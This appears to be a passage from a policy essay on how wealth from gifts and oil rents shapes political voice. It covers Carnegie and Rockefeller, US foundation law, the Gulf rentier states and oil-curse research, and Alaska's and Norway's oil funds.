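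The commissioners split and issued three reports. Walsh and the labour members backed the staff. John Commons, an economist from Wisconsin, and Florence Harriman, a social reformer, thought that private foundations often tried things that governments later took up, and that Congress should investigate thoroughly before legislating. But they wanted the government to treat foundations as competitors, neither subsidising them nor taking their money. To make the government a strong competitor, they proposed a public fund for social welfare, financed by a federal inheritance tax that rose to 15% on what direct heirs received above $1 million. Their proposal would have let voters choose between public and private programmes, somewhat like Taylor's competitive model of charity but with the state as one of the providers.

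Congress adopted none of the proposals for controlling foundations. The Rockefeller Foundation withdrew from research on labour and concentrated on medicine and public health. Bad publicity was probably a large part of the reason, although Gates had always cared most about medicine.

### Taxes, payout rules and attorneys general

Congress had meanwhile started to tax the fortunes. In 1909 it put a 1% tax on company profits above $5,000 and sent the states a constitutional amendment to permit an income tax, according to ProQuest's *61st Congress*. The states ratified the amendment two weeks after the House passed Rockefeller's bill. Congress added a federal estate tax in 1916.

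Congress also exempted charities from the income tax, and from 1917 it let donors deduct their gifts. As tax rates rose, giving became a way to keep control of money that the government would otherwise have taken. Henry Ford and his son Edsel left about nine-tenths of the shares in their car company, all nonvoting, to the Ford Foundation. Their estates paid no tax on those shares, and the family kept control of the company through the voting shares.

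Carnegie would find today's estate tax weak. In 2026 it exempts the first $15 million a person leaves and takes 40% of the rest, but it doesn't tax what goes to charity, so a founder can leave billions untaxed to a foundation that his children run. He owes no income tax on the growth in his shares' value until he sells them, and if he gives away shares in a listed company, he can usually deduct their full market value without paying tax on the gain.

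By the 1960s Congress had learned that some donors were using foundations to hold family businesses together and to lend money to themselves. Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, spent years publicising such cases. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 set rules for what it called private foundations, most of which get their money from one donor or family, and enforced the rules with penalty taxes.

The Act banned nearly all loans, sales and leases between a foundation and its main donors, their relatives and their companies, even at a fair price. An insider who breaks this self-dealing rule now owes 10% of the sum involved for each year, and 200% if he fails to undo the deal. Foundations must also pay out a minimum each year, now about 5% of their investments. Together with their insiders, they may not normally own more than a fifth of a company's voting shares, and they face penalties for lobbying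 or campaigning in elections. The public can read their yearly tax returns, which list their grants. Congress had finally required much of the openness that Walsh's staff had wanted, but it did not limit the size of foundations or choose their causes for them.

The 5% payout rule is looser than it sounds. A foundation with $10 billion has to distribute about $500 million a year, but if its investments earn 8%, it will still end the year $300 million richer. The cost of running its grant programmes counts towards the 5%, and so do gifts to a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants later. These funds have no minimum payout of their own, so a foundation can meet the rule without the money reaching a working charity that year.

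The Act also applies only to donors who choose a private foundation. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, instead set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015 as a company, which can lobby and invest and has no minimum rate of spending. He gave up an immediate tax deduction in return.

State attorneys general enforce a different set of duties. A charity's beneficiaries are usually too loosely defined a group to sue, so the law relies on the attorney general, who can ask a court to recover misused money, remove trustees or close the charity. In 2018 New York's attorney general sued the Donald J. Trump Foundation for spending charitable money on Trump's business and political interests. The foundation agreed to dissolve, and the next year a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used the same kind of power to negotiate with OpenAI in 2025.

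Few offices have the staff to do this often. In 2016 the states together employed about 355 full-time staff to oversee charities, and nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time post. Most attorneys general are elected, which gives voters some influence over them but may tempt them to pursue political enemies and spare popular donors.

The main limitation, which a larger staff would not fix, is that an attorney general mostly holds trustees to the donor's purposes. This works when the purpose is narrow, as with Milton Hershey's school for orphans. But the Rockefeller Foundation's purpose is "the well-being of mankind throughout the world", and it is hard to imagine an honest grant that would breach it. Residents who simply think a foundation is spending its money on the wrong things have no case to bring to the attorney general.

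### Did the gifts calm the public?

Americans continued to make demands of the rich during the years of the greatest giving, which suggests that great gifts did not quiet the public. Carnegie made most of his library grants between 1898 and 1917. In those years the government broke up Standard Oil, the states ratified the income tax amendment, and Congress passed the estate tax and a stronger antitrust law. Union membership rose from roughly half a million to about three million, and reached five million in 1920.

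Unions grew for reasons that had little to do with philanthropy. *Abortive Reform* traces an alliance between the American Federation of Labor and President Wilson's Democrats that produced several labour laws. Unions then grew during the First World War to an extent most of their leaders had never imagined. After that, the government retreated from its support for labour, and membership fell by more than a quarter in three years. Unions' success seems to have depended on how much the government needed workers.

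The timing shows that gifts did not silence the public, but perhaps people would have been angrier without them. Kevane and Sundstrom come closer to testing this, although they designed their study to find out whether libraries encouraged people to vote. They compared turnout in American counties before and after a public library opened or a Carnegie grant arrived between 1870 and 1940. The exact date of a grant depended on accidents such as Bertram's mood, so a sudden change in turnout afterwards would probably have been due to the library. They ran 2,240 versions of the analysis, and the vast majority showed no significant effect. An earlier study using a similar method found that a new newspaper raised turnout by about one percentage point.

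Berkes and Nencka (2020), in *Knowledge Access*, compared towns that built a Carnegie library with towns that qualified for one and applied but never built it. Patenting rose by 7% to 11% in the library towns over the next 20 years. The gifts were therefore useful without making people noticeably less likely to vote, which counts against the first version of the substitution claim. The lack of a clear effect on turnout is equally a problem for admirers such as Priya Shanker, who argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that Carnegie meant libraries to broaden participation in public life. But Kevane and Sundstrom could have missed a small or slow effect, and turnout doesn't measure strikes or pressure on a mayor.

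Gifts are most likely to have kept people quiet in the steel towns, since unions did not win recognition in Carnegie's old mills until 1937. But Homestead's library opened six years after the company beat the union with guards, militia and replacement workers, so the company already had its power when the gift came, as in the third version of the claim.

The antitrust case against Standard Oil ended more gently for Rockefeller than his enemies had hoped. He kept his shares in the successor companies, their price soared, and by 1916 he had become the first person worth $1 billion, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. His gain reflected a weakness in the remedy, and there is no sign that gratitude for his hospitals and universities influenced the judges.

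Donors did get favourable treatment for the gifts themselves. Congress taxed the incomes and estates of the rich but exempted what they gave away, and it wrote no special rules for their foundations until 56 years after New York chartered the Rockefeller Foundation. Rockefeller's generosity may have helped win the exemption, but churches, colleges and hospitals also wanted it, and they had supporters in every congressional district.

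## States that live on oil instead of taxes

Carnegie's library grants committed each town to a yearly tax, which its voters could dispute. Citizens of the Arab oil states in the 1970s and 1980s paid almost no tax, and they had free or very cheap schools and clinics and a good chance of a government job. Oil supplied more than 90% of these governments' revenue, according to Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987). In the Gulf monarchies, the ruling family controlled the oil and therefore nearly everything the state could give away.

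The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its current meaning in 1970, using it for a state that receives large rents from foreigners (Ross, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, 2001). A rent is income from owning something scarce. Under Beblawi's narrower definition, the government must receive the rents directly, and only a few people help to earn them. Oil made up 60% to 80% of output in the Arab oil states but employed only 2% or 3% of workers. A country that lives on tourism would not qualify, because much of its population helps to earn the income. Some writers on AI now use the phrase "intelligence curse" for a similar fear about governments that could live on profits from AI.

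### Four ways oil money could quiet people

Low taxes may leave people with less reason to make demands. A ruler with oil wells doesn't have to bargain with a parliament for money the way seventeenth-century English kings did. Beblawi described an oil state's budget as a promise to spend, with almost no demand for payment, and thought this made citizens "far less demanding in terms of political participation". But the political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever produced demands for democracy, although harsh ones had produced revolts.

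Generous spending may make people content, or give them something to lose. In the early 1950s the emir of Kuwait, Abdullah al-Salim, began buying land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with its market value. Saudi kings had been handing out land since the 1920s, and the government often bought it back. Later the money reached ordinary citizens too. Kuwait reserved shares in new companies for each citizen, and people who didn't want the shares sold their rights to others.

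Oil money may also keep independent groups from forming. Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar relied heavily on merchants for revenue, and Jill Crystal finds in her history of the two countries that oil made the rulers less accountable to the merchants. Scholars disagree about whether such changes were deliberate. Kiren Chaudhry argues that Middle Eastern governments of the 1970s set out to destroy independent institutions and replace them with their own, but Ruth First found no consistent policy of this kind in Libya.

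Finally, a ruler can spend oil money on soldiers and police. The Republic of Congo used an oil boom in the 1990s to build up its army and train a special presidential guard. But the shah of Iran spent much of his oil revenue on the military and still lost power in the 1979 revolution.

Low taxes and generous spending would make people want a political voice less, and the absence of independent groups would make it harder for them to use one. Well-paid police could keep people quiet even if the low taxes and spending had no effect on them. A ruler with oil money can do all of this at once, so it is hard to tell from the silence of an oil state's citizens which of these caused it.

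### The handouts of 2011

In early 2011, uprisings overthrew the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, and the Gulf monarchs responded with money. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $37 billion of benefits in February and about $93 billion more in March. The total was roughly a quarter of the country's 2010 economic output, to be spent over several years. The plans included 500,000 homes, unemployment benefit, and a minimum wage and a bonus of two months' salary for state workers. They also included 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police, so the money was for repression as well as welfare.

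Online activists had called for a "day of rage" on 11 March in Saudi Arabia. The government banned demonstrations the week before and filled Riyadh with police, and almost nobody turned up. The larger package came a week later, so it cannot explain the low turnout. In the oil-producing Eastern Province, members of the Shia minority kept protesting for about two years, and the security forces killed around twenty people. The kingdom still has no elected legislature.

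In January 2011, Kuwait's emir marked several national anniversaries by announcing a gift to every citizen of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and 14 months of free basic food, at a total cost of roughly $5 billion. That November, while the free food was still arriving, protesters stormed the parliament building over allegations that the prime minister had bribed members, and he resigned within two weeks. When the emir changed the voting rules by decree in October 2012, tens of thousands of people marched in some of the largest demonstrations in the country's history.

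On 11 February 2011, the king of Bahrain promised each family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650. A mass uprising began three days later. It ended in March, when security forces cleared the protesters' camp after Saudi and Emirati reinforcements arrived.

The money did not clearly stop a protest in any of the three countries. Kuwaitis had an elected parliament, fairly outspoken newspapers and a tradition of public political meetings, and they used them despite the gift. Saudis had few such ways to complain and faced a much harsher state. Perhaps more people would have protested without the money, especially in Saudi Arabia, but force and the available channels for complaint explain the differences better than the size of the gifts.

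### When the money ran short

The price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, for reasons that had little to do with Gulf politics. If gifts had been holding back demands for a say in government, some of those demands should have returned.

Saudi Arabia cut allowances for state employees in September 2016 and restored them the following April, when calls for protest were circulating online. It introduced a 5% value-added tax, a tax on most purchases, in January 2018, and within days the king granted state workers a monthly cost-of-living payment. In 2020, after another fall in the oil price, the government ended that payment and tripled the tax to 15%. Complaints evidently could win money back for a while, as they could for households that threatened the owner in the mining-town example, but they did not give anyone a vote on taxes.

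Kuwait raised petrol prices in 2016, and in the election that November the opposition and its allies won nearly half the elected seats. Political change had gone further in Algeria after an earlier slump in oil prices. Riots broke out in October 1988, two years after prices collapsed, and the ruling party allowed rivals to organise. When an Islamist party was about to win the parliamentary election in January 1992, the army cancelled it. Algerians had quickly regained a political voice when the money ran short, but the army could still overrule them.

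Kuwait is one of the most oil-dependent countries in the world, yet its parliament could question ministers and vote them out of office, which made it a forum in Bovens's sense. On 10 May 2024 the emir, Mishal al-Ahmad, dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Earlier emirs had shut the parliament in 1976, when oil money was plentiful, and in 1986, when it was scarce, so the price of oil doesn't explain the closures very well. A simpler explanation is that members criticised the government and the emir had the power to dismiss them.

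Since 2024 the government has also stripped tens of thousands of people of Kuwaiti citizenship, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage. State jobs, housing loans and free services depend on citizenship, so a ruler who controls it can withdraw a person's benefits without abolishing any programme. Most of Kuwait's residents are foreigners and never had a full claim to those benefits. Under the sponsorship system that Beblawi described, some paid a citizen part of their earnings to use his name.

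Most citizens pay little under the newer taxes. In January 2025 Kuwait began charging large multinational companies a minimum tax of 15% on their profits. In June 2025 Oman passed the Gulf's first personal income tax, which starts in 2028. The rate will be 5% on income above 42,000 rials (about $109,000) a year, and the government expects the tax to affect around 1% of the population.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

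Ross moved the debate beyond the Gulf by comparing 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic) and related the score to the size of the country's fuel exports five years earlier. He controlled for average income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and how democratic the country had been before. Oil alone lowered the score of a country as dependent on it as Kuwait or Nigeria by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food and farm exports, whose production employs many more people, did not.

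His estimates also imply that oil does more harm where people are poor. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, a new field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points. At an average income of $8,000, the same field would lower it by only 0.16 points, because new wealth also tends to promote democracy and oil makes up a smaller share of a richer economy.

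Ross then tested the explanations. If low taxes explain the link between oil and dictatorship, for example, the link should shrink once the analysis controls for taxes.

| Explanation | What Ross measured | How much the oil effect shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | Share of revenue from taxes on incomes, profits, goods and services | 17% |
| Generous spending | Government consumption as a share of the economy | 7% |
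| No independent groups | Overall size of government in the economy | Not at all |
| Paid security forces | Military spending as a share of the economy | 6% |

Even added together, these reductions come to less than a third of the effect. The measures are crude, especially the one for independent groups, so they may understate how much each explanation matters. Governments that taxed more were more democratic a year later, but the difference faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead. If paying taxes slowly taught people to expect a say, the difference should have lasted longer.

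A larger problem was that countries differ in ways that no list of measures captures, such as colonial history and alliances. Ross reported that when he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Allowing separately for the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula also cut the estimated effect by about 60%, but did not eliminate it.

In a 2011 study using data from 1800 to 2006, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tested whether individual countries, such as Venezuela, became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil or other minerals. Among 53 countries that depended on these resources, they found only eight where resources and democracy moved in opposite directions, as they would under a resource curse. In 19 the two rose and fell together, and in the rest there was no clear pattern. They also found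 no curse in a statistical analysis of up to 163 countries.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and gave two reasons for the disagreement. One is that studying only oil countries cannot show what would have happened to them without oil. Most oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised further and faster.

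The other reason is the long time span. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year. Only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also took much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept terms more favorable to the governments. One estimate that Andersen and Ross cite puts the governments' share of oil profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974. The years when rulers controlled the money therefore make up a small part of Haber and Menaldo's data.

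From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7% a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.70% for countries without oil and 1.56% for oil producers. At those rates, a dictatorship without oil would have had about a 56% chance of becoming democratic over the 22 years, and one with oil about 29%. For countries producing more than $500 of oil per person, the yearly rate was 0.74%.

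The gap opened because other dictatorships began to fall. Oil producers became democratic about as often as before, so oil seems to have helped rulers survive a wave of change that reached their neighbours. The gap remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time, but its size depends heavily on the assumed start date. With a 1980 start, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score by about one point out of 100 within five years, compared with 4.7 points with a 1984 start.

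Andersen and Ross think governments' control of oil profits made the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it without better data on nationalisation. The timing leaves room for other explanations. Many of the countries that became democratic around 1990 had lost the Soviet support they depended on, while the Gulf monarchies had American military protection, which grew after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Still, the basic finding that dictatorships with a lot of oil have lasted longer since about 1980 looks fairly solid. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross reached a similar conclusion and stressed how easily rulers can hide oil revenue inside state-owned companies.

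### Do people who pay taxes demand more?

Comparisons between countries cannot easily separate low taxes from everything else that comes with oil. Experiments can, because researchers decide who pays.

The best evidence comes from a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which Weigel (2020) studied in *The Participation Dividend Of Taxation*. The provincial government randomly chose which of 356 neighbourhoods to send collectors to. Most residents had never paid a formal tax before. In the neighbourhoods with collectors, 11.6% paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income.

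Weigel studied a state's first attempt to tax people, and the effect may fade as they get used to being taxed. Marginalised people may also pay without gaining much of a say. According to ICTD, a research centre on taxation in poorer countries, three-quarters of the people at the meetings were men.

The taxed residents also came to believe that the government had more revenue, lost less of it before it could be spent, and had a greater duty to provide services. They may have turned up because they now thought there was something worth asking for. If so, oil money could lead to the same demands wherever people knew how much of it there was, and a government that hides its oil income would be suppressing those demands.

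Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, compared the effects of windfalls and taxes on 1,863 people in Indonesia as part of a public awareness campaign. People were more motivated to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes, according to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*. In 2022, other researchers used her data and code to check eight of her claims. They reproduced three precisely and four approximately but could not reproduce the eighth, according to the catalogue of replications in FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*. The check supports most of her calculations, but only a new experiment could show whether other people would react the same way.

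Lucy Martin, a political scientist, looked for the reason with a laboratory game in Uganda. A leader divided a pot of money, and a citizen could give up some of her own money to punish him for keeping too much. Citizens punished leaders more readily when the pot came from their own wages than when it was a windfall. Martin explains this by loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it.

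However, the pattern is not reliable. Brandon de la Cuesta, Martin and their colleagues later ran six experiments in Ghana and Uganda and found little consistent difference in how strongly people demanded accountability for taxes, oil revenue and foreign aid. In related work, they found that people's willingness to act depended on whether they felt the money was theirs, which they could feel about oil as well as taxes. They also found that people made weaker demands over taxes hidden in prices than over taxes they noticed paying. That may help explain how Saudi Arabia could triple a tax on purchases without conceding anything.

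Taxes can therefore make people more demanding, but the effect is moderate and depends on people noticing the tax. Windfalls also don't always replace taxes. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compared neighbouring Indonesian districts after a 1999 reform gave some of them a share of resource revenue. Those districts spent more and did not lower their local taxes.

### The source of the money or the people who control it

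Oil money does not seem to be harmful in itself, because its effects vary from place to place. In Latin America, dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*. The political scientist Thad Dunning has argued that oil can make democracy less frightening to the rich, because an elected government can pay for schools and pensions with oil money instead of taxing their wealth. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, oil lowers the cost to the elite of conceding the vote.

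In *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, Morrison studied all nontax government income, including foreign aid. More of this income was associated with higher social spending in dictatorships, lower taxes on elites in democracies, and greater stability in both. On this evidence, the money mostly protects whatever system receives it. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund, so the public in neither place had to win control of the money from a ruling family.

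Rulers' control of the money therefore looks more harmful than its source. Andersen and Ross's results fit this, since oil only began to hold back democracy around the time governments took over the profits. Force matters most when people object, as in Bahrain in 2011 and Algeria in 1992. But its effect is hard to separate from that of controlling the money, because a ruler who controls the money can hire police without asking an elected parliament, which could refuse to pay them.

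Kuwait's rulers once restored a parliament after losing control of the country. When Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, the ruling family fled to Saudi Arabia. It still had billions of dollars invested abroad and kept supporting Kuwaitis in exile, but it needed their backing to claim that it was the rightful government. At a meeting in Jeddah that October, it promised leading Kuwaitis, including members of the opposition, that it would restore the constitution. Elections followed in 1992.

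## Oil income as a public right in Alaska and Norway

Alaska and Norway both found giant oil fields in the late 1960s, when they already had elected legislatures with the power to tax. Both later put oil money into a publicly owned investment fund. Alaska's fund pays eligible residents a yearly dividend, which makes it a common model for proposed AI dividends. Norway's fund pays into the state budget rather than directly to residents.

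### How Alaska's fund works

Alaska sold drilling leases on its North Slope for $900 million in 1969 and spent the proceeds on infrastructure and social programmes. A few years later, with a pipeline under construction and far more oil money expected, many politicians wanted to put some of it where they could not spend it. The state constitution forbids earmarking revenue for a particular purpose, so they needed an amendment. Voters approved one in 1976 by 75,588 votes to 38,518, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*.

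The amendment puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and some related income into the Permanent Fund. The state may invest this principal but cannot spend it unless voters amend the constitution again. Investment earnings go to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", a phrase later disputed in court.

The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, a state corporation with six trustees, manages the investments, and an outside firm audits it every year. The corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026) puts the fund at $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026. About $18 billion of that was in an earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend.

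Governor Jay Hammond, who proposed the fund, hoped residents who received a share of its income would defend it against politicians. In 1980 the legislature approved a dividend that paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that this denied newcomers equal protection, and later that year the state paid its first dividends, of $1,000 each. From 1983 to 2015 the payments followed a formula in state law, according to Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026).

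The formula adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total, and assigns half of that to dividends. If the fund earned $6 billion every year, the five-year total would be $30 billion and the dividend pool $3.15 billion. Divided among 630,000 people, that would come to $5,000 each.

### The 2016 veto and *Wielechowski v. State*

In 2016, after the oil price collapsed, the legislature approved the formula amount, an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker cut it to $695.65 million with a veto, which legislators did not override. Each recipient got $1,022, about half what they had expected.

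Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators. They pointed out that the 1976 amendment exempted the fund from the ban on earmarking, and argued that the phrase "unless otherwise provided by law" let the legislature earmark the fund's income too. They said the dividend law had done this, so the money should go to residents automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto.

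The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The judges held that the exemption covered royalties going into the fund but not income coming out of it. They read the phrase about income as only allowing the legislature to keep the money outside the general budget. They found almost no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had discussed such a large change to the budget system. The delegates who wrote the constitution in the 1950s had considered earmarking "a fiscal evil", because they wanted every programme to justify its funding each year. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

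The formula is still in state law, but the governor and legislature can ignore it, as a critic quoted in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* complained. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including an energy payment, and $1,312 in 2023. In 2024 it was $1,702, including an energy rebate, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). The $1,000 paid in 2025 was the lowest since 1982 after inflation, according to Sabbatini (2026) in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*. The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 in energy relief funded by high oil prices during the Iran war. Keithley (2026), who campaigns against the cuts, writes in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* that the formula would have paid roughly $3,900 this year.

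Alaskans are still in a stronger position than the tenants of Pullman or the citizens of Kuwait. The state can cut everyone's dividend, but it cannot lawfully stop one person's because she criticised the governor. Eligibility depends on published rules, and anyone the state wrongly rejects can appeal. People convicted of felonies can lose a dividend, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) explains how those whose convictions a court later overturned can request the dividends they missed.

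### Work, poverty and public services

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether the dividend made people work less by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have cut their hours while recipients' extra spending created jobs for others. The dividend has usually been between one and two thousand dollars, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to live on.

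The dividend matters most to poor households. Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, estimated that in the early 2010s it reduced poverty among Indigenous people in rural Alaska from about 28% to under 22%. Fortune (2025) reports that other families spend it on tyres or a winter holiday.

Berman has called cutting the dividend "the most regressive tax ever proposed". By Keithley's figure, the 2026 shortfall is about $2,700 a person, or $10,800 for a family of four. That is 20% of a $54,000 income but 2% of a $540,000 one. However, the state spends the money it keeps on schools and other services that poorer families also use, so the overall effect on these families depends on what the services are worth to them.

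The conflict between dividends and services sharpened in 2018, when a new law made the fund pay for both. Each year the state can now take 5% of the fund's average value over five of the previous six years, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). This transfer provides about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax, so legislators have few other sources of revenue. The current year's transfer is about $4 billion. Paying 600,000 people $1,000 each costs $0.6 billion, and paying them $3,900 each would cost over $2.3 billion, more than half the transfer.

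Alaskans have strongly defended the dividend. In an advisory vote in 1999, 83% opposed spending some of the fund's income on government. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, and the next year he vetoed more than $400 million of spending, including about $130 million for the state university. His opponents launched a campaign to recall him, and he settled for much smaller cuts. The dividend that year was $1,606, far below the amount set by the formula.

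More recently, legislators have tended to put services ahead of the dividend. In 2025 they overrode Dunleavy's veto of a permanent increase in school funding and in the same session set the dividend at $1,000. In a 2017 survey for the Economic Security Project, which supports cash payments, nearly two-thirds of Alaskans said they would rather pay a state income tax than lose the dividend. The dividend therefore competes with public services mainly because politicians have been unwilling to bring back taxes. There is little sign that it has turned Alaskans against public services.

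The dividend has not made Alaskans politically passive either. Most pay no state tax on their income, yet they have fought over this money in elections, legislative sessions and a constitutional lawsuit. This fits the African experiments in which people were more willing to act when they felt that the money was theirs. Alaskans seem less interested in how the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation invests it. When auditors presented the accounts for the year to June 2025 to the corporation's audit committee, the committee opened the floor for public comment and nobody had asked to speak, according to the *APFC Board of Trustees Ethics Audit Cybersecurity Committee Meeting Packet* (2026).

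The fund also depends on the legislature. In the year to June 2026, legislators did not approve the transfer of about $1.5 billion that protects the principal from inflation. The constitutional amendment that the trustees propose in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2025 APFC Annual Report* would make this protection automatic but leave the dividend to the legislature. Writing the dividend formula into the constitution would give residents a firmer claim to a share of the fund, but it would also leave future legislators less to spend on schools in a bad year.

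### How Norway spends its oil money

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns stakes in many oil and gas fields, and holds about two-thirds of the shares in Equinor, the largest producer. The state's oil income goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which parliament created in 1990. The Ministry of Finance sets the investment strategy, and the central bank, Norges Bank, invests the money abroad. Money can leave the fund only when parliament votes to transfer it to the state budget.

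The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is more than $2 trillion, or about 3.9 million kroner for each resident.

Since 2001 Norwegian governments have followed a rule that the state should, over time, spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. The estimate was 4% of the fund's value until 2017, when the government lowered it to 3%. At the fund's current size, that allows about 660 billion kroner a year, or nearly 118,000 kroner a person. The 3% estimate looks cautious, since the fund earned 4.3% a year after inflation and costs between 1998 and 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the central bank that manages the fund.

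The spending rule is a political guideline that no court enforces. Parliament can exceed it, as it did during the pandemic in 2020, and could abolish the fund by an ordinary vote. Norway's fund thus has less legal protection than Alaska's principal, but for decades the main parties have broadly supported saving the money. Any government that broke the rule in a good year would have to defend the decision in an open budget debate.

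The fund's managers publish its investments, its votes at company meetings and the companies it has excluded on ethical grounds, so Norwegians can see much of what it does. On 22 October the managers announced that the fund had lost 278 billion kroner in the three months to September.

However, individual Norwegians have no share to collect. Despite the word "pension" in its name, the fund holds no personal accounts, and by law nobody can sue it. People do have enforceable rights under other laws to hospital treatment, schooling and state pensions, which the fund partly finances. A Norwegian who thinks the state is saving too much can vote for a party that would spend more.

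### The ethics council

In 2004 the Norwegian government created a Council on Ethics to advise on whether the fund's investments broke its ethical guidelines. The council could recommend excluding companies for reasons such as involvement in serious human rights abuses or making nuclear weapons. Its advice gave critics a way to challenge particular investments.

In 2025 a public dispute broke out over the fund's stakes in Israeli companies connected with the war in Gaza. Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025) reports that the ethical guidelines could also have forced the fund to sell its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies because of their links to the war. European Pensions' *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG* reports that parliament voted 85 to 17 that November to suspend the guidelines while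 a committee reviewed them. The council still passes information to Norges Bank but no longer recommends exclusions.

*The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, from NYU Stern's Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the decision effectively shields sufficiently large companies from divestment. The government replies that the fund should remain a broad investor in world markets. Both points have some force, because Norwegians now rely on the profits of the companies they might want to punish. Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, asks whether a welfare state that depends on the fund's returns can still maintain high ethical standards.

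In October 2026 the committee recommended giving Norges Bank more responsibility for dealing with problem companies (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026) and allowing the fund to invest in some makers of nuclear weapons. The Greens and the Socialist Left attacked the weapons proposal, and the Labour government needs both parties to pass its budget (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). They therefore have leverage during the public consultation that comes before the government's proposal.

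### Who controls the money

The four questions give different answers for Alaska's fund, its dividend and the money that Norway transfers to its budget.

| Arrangement | Who sets the amount? | Who chooses the use? | Who can withdraw it? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's principal | The constitution, at a quarter of royalties or more | The trustees, within the investments the law allows | Voters, by amending the constitution | Alaskans, in the state courts |
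| Alaska's dividend | The legislature, subject to the governor's veto | Each recipient | The legislature or the governor, in any year | Eligible residents, but only for the sum approved that year |
| Norway's transfer to its budget | Parliament, guided by the 3% rule | Parliament | Parliament, by an ordinary vote | Voters, at the next election |

Both systems are very different from a gift, because the public can remove the people who make the decisions. But Alaska's universal payment, which had followed a formula for more than thirty years, could still fall by half in one summer because the constitution protected the fund but not the size of the payment.

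### Did democracy have to come before the oil?

Norway's parliament dates from 1814 and won effective control over governments in 1884. By 1913 women could vote in national elections on the same terms as men. The state already collected high taxes when drillers found the Ekofisk field in 1969, and it kept collecting them afterwards. Alaska drafted its constitution in 1955 and 1956 and became a state in 1959, about a decade before the North Slope oil discovery.

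In both places, oil companies negotiated with governments that voters could remove. Existing rules also limited what politicians could do with the new money, and in Alaska a court decided the case over the dividend based on a clause that predated the fund.

The effect of having democracy before oil is hard to separate from the effects of other advantages. Norway was fairly prosperous and had a capable civil service before it found oil, and Alaska belonged to a larger democracy whose courts could overrule its legislature. A country can also become democratic after it finds oil, as Venezuela did. It was a major oil exporter by the late 1920s, became a democracy in 1958 and held competitive elections for four decades, but its elected governments failed to build lasting savings from the oil booms of the 1970s. Hugo Chávez, an elected president who took office in 1999, later brought the national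 oil company under his control and spent much of its income outside the ordinary budget.

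## What donors' money does to critics and public agendas

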